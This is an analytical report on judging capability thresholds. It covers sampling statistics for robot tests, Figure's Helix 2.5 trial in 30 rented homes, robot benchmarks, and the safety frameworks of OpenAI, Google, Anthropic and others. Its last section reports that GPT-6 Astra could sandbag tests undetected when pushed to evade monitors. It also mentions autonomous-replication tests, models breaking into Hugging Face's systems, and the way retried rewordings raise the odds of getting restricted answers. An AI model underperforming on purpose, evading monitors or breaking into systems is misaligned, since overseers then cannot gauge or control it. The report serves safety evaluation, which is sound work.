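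Suppose 60% of the population lives in houses and 40% in small, cluttered flats. The robot passes in 95% of the houses and 50% of the flats, which is 77% overall, so it fails an 80% requirement. If only 10% of the homes in a convenience sample are flats, the robot will pass in about 90% of the sample. A bigger sample chosen the same way makes the tester more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. With 100 homes, 87 passes would appear to show that the robot meets the threshold, and the tester would expect about 90.

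In a stratified sample, the tester divides the population into groups and draws homes at random within each one. With 30 homes, that means 18 houses and 12 flats. This guarantees that flats make up 40% of the sample, as they do of the population, and in this example it lowers the standard error from 7.7 points to 6.5. The tester could also visit extra flats to study the robot's problems there, provided the final calculation still gives flats 40% of the weight.

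Neither method works well if many households refuse, because people who let a robot and its engineers in may have tidier homes or fewer small children than those who don't. Willing households may be the right population for a claim about likely customers, but a tester making a claim about all homes should report how many households refused and, as far as possible, compare their homes with those tested.

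*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that practitioners often recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases chosen to include unusual situations and known kinds of failure. A suite of such deliberately difficult cases can quickly reveal a dangerous weakness, but, as with LIBERO-Plus, its pass rate isn't an estimate of success in ordinary settings.

### Testing until something passes

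Developers release new versions often, and each test gives them another chance to pass by luck. Suppose every version works in just under 80% of homes, so each has about a 4.4% chance of passing in all 14. If a developer tests ten versions in separate samples of homes, the chance that at least one passes is about 36%.

This problem is worst near the threshold. If all ten versions worked in 70% of homes, the chance of at least one false pass would be only about 7%. But a company is likely to test most often when its robot is close to passing.

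Extending an unsuccessful test causes a similar error. Each sample size in the table is valid if the tester chooses it in advance. But a tester who starts with 14 homes, continues to 22 after one failure, and goes on to 30 after two raises the chance of a false pass from 4.4% to 8.6%.

If the company knows it will test ten versions, it can divide the 5% error allowance among them. Each version then has to pass in 24 out of 24 homes. The company can also treat the first success as provisional and retest that version in new homes. It should also publish the number of versions it tested, because a reader who sees only the successful result can't make the correction.

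Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every home. Many use an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is false. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that a tester who accepts the claim only when the e-value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting it wrongly. Multiplying independent e-values gives another e-value, so evidence can accumulate from one home to the next.

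To test the claim that a robot works in more than 80% of homes, the tester could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each pass, and halve it after each failure. If the robot works in exactly 80% of homes, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even if the tester checks it after every home and continues indefinitely.

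This flexibility requires testing more homes. The score takes 26 consecutive passes to reach 20, while the fixed test needs only 14 passes. A more aggressive rule would multiply the score by 1.25 after each pass and set it to zero after a failure. It also needs only 14 passes, but one failure ends the test. If the company plans to test ten versions, it can require a score of 200 from each, which takes 45 consecutive passes under the first rule. The chance of wrongly passing at least one version is then at most 5%.

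The 5% limit is the chance that a robot passes if it falls short of the threshold, not the chance that it falls short if it has passed. Suppose five of 100 versions of a robot meet the threshold and always pass, while the other 95 each have a 5% chance of passing. About five of those 95 will pass, so roughly half of the versions that pass don't meet the threshold. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) confuses these two probabilities in the formal statement of one theorem, although it describes the error probability correctly elsewhere.

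### Sample sizes and savings in robotics

Most recent robotics work on sample sizes is about comparing two control models, which roboticists call policies. According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues, a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. The number rises if trials in the same home are correlated or the tester makes several comparisons.

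Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In that study, detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a one-point gain took about 36. Repeating the same 500 tasks can't show whether the gain would carry over to other software.

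Pairing reduces the number of trials needed if the two policies tend to fail in the same situations. Both policies attempt a task from the same starting arrangement, and the comparison depends on the pairs in which only one succeeds. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs (114 trials) are enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one if the policies' results differ in 30% of pairs. Separate samples would require 186 trials.

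Abuelsamen recommends about 100 trials to report a single success rate to within ten points. For a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials, and the same precision requires about 93 objects. Half of the 40 surveyed papers that reported tests on unseen objects used ten or fewer objects. The same reasoning applies to homes, but a trial in 93 homes would be very large.

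Simulation can replace some physical trials. The 2025 paper on imperfect simulators runs the same tests in simulation and on a real robot, then uses the pairs to correct a larger set of simulated results. Abuelsamen reports that this saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulated and real results are closely correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero.

Sequential testing can save more trials. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed comparisons between a robot policy with broad prior training and one trained from scratch for each task. The original plan required 500 trials on real robots and 2,000 in simulation.

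| Measure of success | Trials saved on real robots | Trials saved in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 16% to 25% | 25% to 35% |
| Partial credit | About 45% | About 70% |

Partial credit saves more trials because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that doesn't move. On an apple-cutting task, partial scores settled the comparison after 29 trials per policy, while pass-or-fail results hadn't settled it after 50.

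The larger savings don't carry over to a coverage threshold, because the threshold counts only finished tasks. Partial credit can show that one robot makes more progress than another, but not how many tasks it finishes. These sequential methods also assume independent trials. If the tester makes many attempts in each home, the test can end early with high confidence about the few homes visited and very little evidence about any others.

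## How close are robots to 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar homes?

The closest test of Wang's threshold so far is probably one that Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, published in September 2026. Figure took its robots to 30 homes they had never entered and had them attempt three chores. The robots succeeded in 56% of attempts, which is well short of the threshold on any reading that counts the combinations of task and home that a robot can handle.

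### Thirty rented homes

Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of footage. The robots ran Helix 2.5, Figure's newest control model. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the company's write-up, gives the rules of the trial.

The robots attempted each chore 140 times. To tidy the living room, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys into a basket. To do the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make the bed, it had to spread out the duvet and place its upper corners and two pillows at the head of the bed. Before each attempt, staff threw toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels haphazardly, or messed up the bedding.

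Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot that left one toy on the floor failed. It also failed if a person had to step in for safety or if it ran out of time. The limits were one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

| Chore | Helix 2.5 | Success rate | Without pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 12 of 140 | 9% |
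| Tidy toys | 56 of 140 | 40% | 7 of 140 | 5% |
| Make the bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 16 of 140 | 11% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% | 35 of 420 | 8% |

The comparison model had the same architecture, training settings and data about the three chores as Helix 2.5, but it started from random weights, while Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Since only this pretraining differed, it very likely caused the improvement. Little of the pretraining data showed the three chores, as none of them made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Figure reports a 9% success rate for the comparison model, but 박 points out that the counts in Figure's chart give 8%.

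Figure used a demanding definition of "unfamiliar". It collected no data in the 30 homes and set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the trial. An AI model checked that these objects did not appear in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed the results of that check. Figure also didn't use results from the homes to choose which version of the robot's model to test. The homes were therefore new to the robot and absent from its training data, and the trial nearly met the stricter condition that they also be new to the developer.

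The model had already been trained on the chores, though. Figure describes the trial as "zero-shot", meaning without specific training, but 腾讯科技 explains that this applies only to the homes and objects. Figure tuned a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from other places. Under Wang's formula, a robot would have to work out from an instruction which chore its owner wants, which a version trained only to fold towels doesn't have to do.

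### Applying the 80/80 rule

With three chores, a home can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a robot has to pass all three to reach 80%. If the attempts were spread evenly and the pass mark was an 80% success rate, the totals show that Helix 2.5 missed the threshold in these 30 homes, even though they don't show how many attempts succeeded in each home.

Toy tidying succeeded 40% of the time on average, so it could have reached 80% in at most half the homes, and only if it always failed in the other half. By the same arithmetic, towel folding could have reached 80% in at most 78% of the homes, and bed-making in at most 84%. The robot therefore covered all three chores in at most 15 of the 30 homes, which misses the threshold on the setting-first reading. It also misses the threshold on the task-first reading, because bed-making is the only chore it could have covered in 80% of homes. These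 limits assume the most favourable possible spread of successes, so the real figures are probably much lower.

A simpler test is to count a chore as done if its success rate across all the homes is at least 80%. Helix 2.5 fell short of that rate on all three chores.

The result may not hold for homes in general, because Figure might have rented 30 unusually difficult ones. A robot that covers all three chores in 80% of homes must succeed in at least 64% of attempts overall, because it needs an 80% success rate in those homes. This happens to equal the earlier 64% bound on average coverage.

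Helix 2.5's pooled rate of 56% is below that 64% bound, but the margin of error depends on how strongly results from the same home are correlated. There were 420 attempts, an average of 14 per home. If all of them were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 61%. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same home, the limit would be just under 64%, and with a correlation of 0.2 it would be about 65%. The pooled rate therefore doesn't clearly rule out that Helix 2.5 meets the threshold in homes generally.

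The toy-tidying result indicates that the robot falls short of the threshold, assuming the 30 homes resemble a random sample. Both readings require the robot to cover toy tidying in 80% of homes, so it must succeed at this chore at least 64% of the time. The upper limit on its success rate would be about 58% even if every attempt in a given home had the same outcome, which would make the 140 attempts count as only 30 independent ones.

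爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, the company's head of AI, stressed in Figure's launch video that the robot had succeeded in all 30 homes. This is a much weaker achievement than it sounds, because with 14 attempts per home, a robot that succeeded only 20% of the time would be expected to succeed at least once in about 29 of the 30.

### Unfamiliar homes or an unreliable robot?

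The chores are long, so small errors add up. If a robot succeeds with each of 14 toys 94% of the time, and the attempts are independent, it clears the whole room only 40% of the time. To clear the room 80% of the time, it would need to succeed with each toy 98.4% of the time, or about three quarters fewer failures. The towels require a smaller improvement, from about 89% to 95% per towel. If the task had been "put a toy in the basket", Helix 2.5 would probably have passed an 80% mark on average.

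The robot can sometimes recover from errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. It cleared the room in about a minute and a half, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

Two other roboticists criticised the results within days, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. Tony Zhao, who runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, objected that the robot fails nearly half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but took the numbers as proof that robots trained by imitation can't generalise. In his view, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

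Ensslen's standard is far stricter than Wang's, and meeting an 80% threshold could never satisfy it. The results are also hard to reconcile with a complete failure to generalise, because pretraining on other people's activities in other places raised success from 8% for the untrained model to 56%.

Another of Figure's comparisons suggests that many of the remaining failures have little to do with the homes being unfamiliar. Its previous model, Helix 02, learned from data collected in the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, working in 30 new homes and using half as much data about the chores, matched the success rate Helix 02 had at a single site. If a robot does no better in a home where it has trained, it probably fails because it is unreliable in general. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it supports Zhao's criticism more than Ensslen's.

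Zhao is a competitor, and Sunday has published a much higher success rate for its own ACT-2 model, which folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). 极客公园 warns against comparing the two figures directly, since Sunday counts each garment separately while Figure's robot has to fold four towels in a row and put them all away. At Sunday's rate, a robot would still fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Helix 2.5, so the longer sequence explains only part of the gap. Differences in the robots, fabrics, basket or test locations could explain the rest.

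Figure expects more data to improve its success rate. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement, and extrapolating from the first three models' errors gave the fourth's very accurately. But a robot can make smaller errors on average and still fail a chore by dropping the last toy. For finished chores, there are only two data points, 8% without Index and 56% with it, which are too few to estimate how much data 80% would require.

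### Three chores in one region

Three chores are too few to show that a robot can do 80% of household tasks, even if it succeeds at all of them. If Figure had drawn the three chores at random from a long list and the robot had covered them all, we could be 95% confident only that it covers at least 37% of the list, by the same reasoning that applies to homes. To be 95% confident that it covers at least 80%, we would need to see it cover 14 randomly chosen chores without a failure.

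Figure also chose the chores itself and had training data for each one. They are a reasonable test of walking, handling rigid and soft objects, and using both hands. But they don't include washing up, cooking, wiping surfaces or taking out the rubbish, and none requires the robot to use an appliance, handle liquids or avoid breaking anything fragile. The writer for 爱范儿 was disappointed by the short list, and suggested that an 80% to 90% success rate on 10 to 12 chores would bring robots close to working in homes without first collecting data there.

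The homes are a narrow sample too. All 30 are in one of the richest regions of the United States, and Figure could only test homes that someone would rent to it. Their furniture and layouts may differ a lot from those of a small flat in Shanghai. 极客公园's reporter thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Figure's staff made the mess, whereas a family's own mess might include charging cables between the sofa cushions or a pile of toys blocking the way. Children and pets may also move things while the robot works.

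Robots have done much worse on a wider range of chores. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots failed about 88% of household tasks in the spring of 2026. That figure predates Helix 2.5 and isn't directly comparable to its 56%, because the tasks, robots and conditions differ. But it is a reason not to assume that a robot would succeed as often at other housework as it does with towels, toys and beds.

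### Rapid progress on benchmarks

Robot benchmarks cover more tasks than Figure's trial did, and their scores have risen quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into an index of robot policies. For five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, it calculates the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November.

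This measure counts the share of tasks on which a policy meets an 80% pass mark, so we can compare it with Wang's share of tasks. The best policy passes 43% of tasks, a little over half of the 80% target. If the share kept rising by 18 points every three months, it would reach 80% in about six months. At the previous year's pace of eight points, it would take more than four and a half years. We have little confidence in either estimate, because the faster pace is based on a single three-month period and the last tasks on a list are often the hardest.

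The measure also doesn't show how well a robot would do across 80% of unfamiliar homes. The best policy may complete a benchmark task 80% of the time on the benchmark's own table and much less often in a new kitchen. If the benchmark is simulated, a real robot may do worse even on the same task. Robocurve, a start-up that builds robot evaluations, warns on its Y Combinator page that models that look strong in simulation can perform very differently in the real world.

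Playground's most dramatic numbers are harder to relate to coverage. Its index compares policies by their odds of outscoring each other on the same benchmark. The leader's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0. A policy can have those odds and still fail most of the tasks if π0 fails even more.

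Real robots still perform poorly on the hardest tasks. Playground reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of them on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs nearly $12 in model use, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, including failed attempts. Playground projects that the top model would finish about nine in ten after another year of progress at the pace since September. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

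A much higher RoboDojo-RC score, 97%, covers only six of 18 tasks. It is also inconsistent with a result of 60% on one of those six, if every trial counts equally as pass or fail. With 20 trials per task, 60% means eight failures, so even a perfect record on the other five tasks would give 112 successes out of 120, or 93%. The 97% may include partial credit or weight the tasks differently. Even if the robot reached the pass mark on the other five tasks, it would have shown that it could do only five of the 18, or 28%.

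Another recent result comes closer to 80% of tasks, but on a list of only eight. A research team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs for a two-armed robot, then ran the programs without the model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.1% over the eight tasks, with 30 trials each. If the pass mark for each task is 80%, a task has to fail at least seven trials to miss it. There were 19 failures in total, so at most two tasks could have missed the mark. The robot therefore passed at least six of the eight tasks, or 75%. It would need a seventh to reach 80%, and we can't tell from the total whether it passed one. All the trials also used the same type of robot platform, so they are weak evidence about new homes.

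A benchmark from November 2026 varies both tasks and settings, as Wang's formula requires. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid made by Wang's company, in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. These scenes match "unfamiliar settings" much better than a fixed table does, but ten are too few to confirm the second 80%. Even if a model passed in all ten, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it passes in at least 74% of such scenes.

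### What has changed since February?

Just before most of this progress, Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks on a five-step scale from early research to full commercial use. Only two, picking varied items in warehouses and navigating underwater, were in full commercial use. None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory stage.

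| Household task | Rating in February 2026 | Main gap at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | No commercial use with a full range of clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots often failed on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do the whole job |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spilled water, and no tests with new plants |
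| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad |

Robots covered two of the six tasks, or 33%, if "validated in lab" counts as covered, and none if the standard is commercial use. Both figures are upper limits for any single robot, because Rivière and Denain rated each task by the robot that did it best.

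Rivière and Denain's main finding was that transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, separates demonstrations from useful products. They found that companies had rarely demonstrated it and that most robots were tuned for specific tasks in specific settings. Physical Intelligence had already tested π0.5 in new homes, but in February Rivière and Denain saw no sign that Figure's robot could tidy a new location. Seven months later, Figure published success counts for Helix 2.5 from 30 new locations, though the model still needed separate tuning for each chore.

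The trial also fits their ranking of household tasks, since towels, toys and beds all fall under laundry and tidying, the two tasks they considered closest to real use. Helix 2.5 gives us no reason to raise the ratings of the other four.

Their expectations for language models now look too modest. They expected general-purpose language models to help increasingly with the thinking parts of a robot's job, such as deciding where objects belong, while specialised models handled the movements. Even supervision was difficult earlier in 2026, when Anthropic found that a language model supervising a specialised robot policy did worse overall than the policy on its own, although the best supervisors recovered most of the loss and helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do alone. But by November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which control robots by writing code, ranked first and second in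 Playground's index, ahead of every specialised robot model.

It is unclear why they improved so much. Across 21 language models, those better at coding usually control robots better too, but the two leading models score much higher than their coding results predict. Playground believes AI companies are now training their models specifically to use robots. If that training resembles the benchmarks, some of the gains may not carry over to people's homes.

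Precise movements are a less certain case. Rivière and Denain's February review found that robots were slow and often unreliable at inserting small objects such as keys. Playground recorded no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on them have risen 21-fold since. That rise probably makes the review's finding about reliability outdated, but not its finding about transfer, since the review required robots to handle keys and locks they had never seen.

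Rivière and Denain set a higher threshold for a useful household robot than Wang does. They estimate that a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would create a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. Helix 2.5 folds a set of four towels 62% of the time, and Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's robot at $130,000.

Rivière and Denain didn't consider slow robots a serious problem, because a household robot can work while its owner is out. That still seems right for Helix 2.5, but a robot controlled by a large language model has running costs that their review didn't consider. Attempts at the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks cost nearly $12 each, so 15 attempts cost about as much as a professional cleaner's visit in the United States, for which they give an average price of $175.

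## How do AI developers' safety policies decide that a capability threshold is crossed?

Developers describe a dangerous ability in words and run relevant tests, and then a group inside the company judges whether the model has it. Most of these thresholds are less exact than Wang's milestone for robots, but crossing one obliges the developer to act, unlike reaching his milestone.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

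OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of harm, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how AI could help cause it. The capability threshold is what an AI model would have to be able to do to help in that way. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

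Testers can't stage a real disaster, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI runs automated tests and gives each one an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability being tested. Experts can then examine the model more closely. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

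Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) has similar steps. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one, to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. An alert threshold can be based on expert opinion as well as test scores. When a model reaches one, Google investigates. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it means that the threshold can move after a model has reached it.

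Neither framework lists the warning scores. OpenAI has figures for both the harm and the tests, but has published only those for the harm. It describes the capability that connects the tests to the harm only in words.

Some tests can also help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. For example, a model that can't break into a weakly defended network almost certainly can't break into a well-defended one, but a model that can break into the first may still fail at the second.

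A low test score shows that a model is below a capability threshold only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes this problem, which researchers call sandbagging, or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

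Many models will therefore score too high for the tests to rule out danger, but not high enough to show that the models are dangerous. OpenAI has sometimes treated such a model as having crossed the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who think it is safe. Google includes the same burden in a lower-level threshold on stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

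### What the thresholds leave out

The table compares the thresholds for automated AI research and cyber attack against the parts of a coverage claim. It includes the AI research threshold from the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set no threshold for cyber attack but listed it as an area needing more investigation.

| Threshold | Tasks | Settings | Pass mark | Combining rule |
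|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, research automation | All of a team's work | "Any" team at Google that works on AI capabilities | None for quality; costs must be comparable | 100% implied |
| Google, research acceleration | None listed | AI development as a whole | "Substantially" faster progress | One overall speed |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | None listed | Every OpenAI researcher | As useful as a strong mid-career engineer | None |
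| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | All AI research | None named | Superhuman, or five times the speed of 2024 | Either is enough |
| Anthropic (2025), AI research | All of an entry-level remote researcher's work | Anthropic | None | 100% implied |
| Google, cyber | "High impact" attacks | None named | "Sufficient" help | Added expected harm |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Reasonably hardened" targets for whole operations | None | Either is enough |
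| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws, or whole attacks of a new kind | "Many" hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | None, but the model works without human help | Either is enough |

None of these thresholds gives a success rate per task or the share of settings in which the model must succeed.

### "Fully automate"

A model crosses Google's automation threshold when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities. "Fully" sets the share of tasks at 100%. The share of settings depends on what "any" means. If it means every team, the threshold is 100% of tasks in 100% of settings. If one team is enough, a model could cross the threshold much earlier by replacing a small team whose work is unusually routine.

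When both percentages are 100%, their order doesn't matter, because the setting-first, task-first and common-core readings all require the model to cover every task in every team. The missing pass mark matters more. Human researchers often fail because most new ideas don't work, so Google would have to decide how many times a model may fail and still count as doing the team's job. The cost condition is easier to check, since Google knows what its teams cost.

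Google defines its lower research threshold by the pace of AI progress instead of a list of tasks. A model reaches it if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google can judge this partly from its own rate of progress, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research. It therefore doesn't have to build a test for every research task, but a model crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

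OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is "fully automated AI R&D", which it defines as either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained speedup in progress. The speedup must produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and it must last for several months. OpenAI calls this second definition a lagging indicator. At that pace, a company that waited three months to be sure would by then have built about three new generations of models.

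We can convert a speed-up like this into a share of work. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take a share f of research time, while people do the rest at the old pace. Research then becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires f to be 80%, so OpenAI's figure is equivalent to AI covering 80% of research, measured by working time.

The conversion is rough because AI's share of the work takes some time, which raises the coverage needed, and AI may also help people with the remainder, which lowers it. Waiting for computers can also limit the speedup, no matter how much of the researchers' work AI does. If 30% of research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI instantly does everything else, research becomes only 3.3 times as fast. A model could then replace every researcher without meeting OpenAI's speed condition, though it might still qualify as a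 superhuman scientist.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a higher research threshold that was also based on speed. A model would cross it by compressing two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. By the same formula, doubling the speed requires AI to cover half of research, measured by working time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the comparison to an entry-level researcher was replaced by a much more demanding one. The new version refers to fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams, in AI and other fields that could affect the balance of power.

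### "Many hardened systems"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can develop working exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". "Many" refers to the number of systems rather than the share, so ten systems might be enough even if they were a tiny fraction of the world's critical systems.

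This condition has the same ambiguity as Wang's sentence. Suppose a model finds only minor flaws in nine systems and only severe flaws in a tenth system. It has found both kinds across the ten systems but never both in the same system, and the wording leaves unclear whether that meets the condition.

The other condition is that the model can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The High threshold includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The two levels therefore differ in how well defended the target is and how new the strategy has to be, but OpenAI gives no scale for either.

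Google's cyber threshold is even less like "X% of tasks in Y% of settings". A model crosses it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the uplift against a world without generative AI, so it has to estimate what attackers would do with and without the model, and how much damage would follow. If defenders improved their networks, a model that had crossed the threshold might not cross it when reassessed, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

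### Policies that did use scores

Some developers have tied commitments to a definite score. Anthropic's tests for autonomous replication in 2023 and 2024 used a rule close to a coverage threshold. The tests were meant to detect early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and it set off a warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus was tested on five tasks and failed at least three.

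A model could cross this threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. By comparison, a robot needs an average success rate of at least 51% to cover 80% of tasks in 80% of homes with a pass mark of 80%. The low pass mark suits a warning, because a model that copies itself successfully once in ten tries is already a concern. It also makes the test harder to run, because a model with a success rate of exactly 10% has a 35% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts.

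Anthropic dropped this trigger in October 2024 and replaced it with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also added thresholds for AI research. Reaching the checkpoint led to further evaluation but did not automatically lead to stronger safeguards. Five tasks were probably too few for an automatic trigger, because the result on a single task could change the outcome.

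Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, committed in its 2024 policy to put a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities in place if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of competition-style programming problems. The score is a pooled rate on one list of tasks in one test setup. Anyone with access to the model could check it, but the problems aren't dangerous in themselves. Magic used the score to decide when to start testing for danger, and a benchmark can be much less informative for that purpose than it would need to be for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

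xAI's 2025 policy set two limits for release. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits apply to how a model behaves, not to what it is able to do. A very capable model with good safeguards could meet them as easily as a weak one.

The one-in-20 limit is also an average, so it is less strict than it appears if users can retry. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, and each rewording of a query has an independent 4% chance of success. A user who tries 20 versions then has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

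### How OpenAI reached a Critical verdict

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer applies these vague phrases. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

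Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules but allowed others to continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on when the new safeguards counted as specified.

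*Path to Astra* (2026) reported OpenAI's decision on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then worked with experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

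The 20 recent flaws were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, so on the grid they count as 20 tasks in one setting. The expert tests add a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have tested more systems than it described, but the published evidence covers very few, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model's release, says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". That summary resembles the first condition but omits the words "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't say which of the two conditions Astra had met.

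An outside test gives a better idea of how often Astra succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, which gives models security objectives to achieve on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

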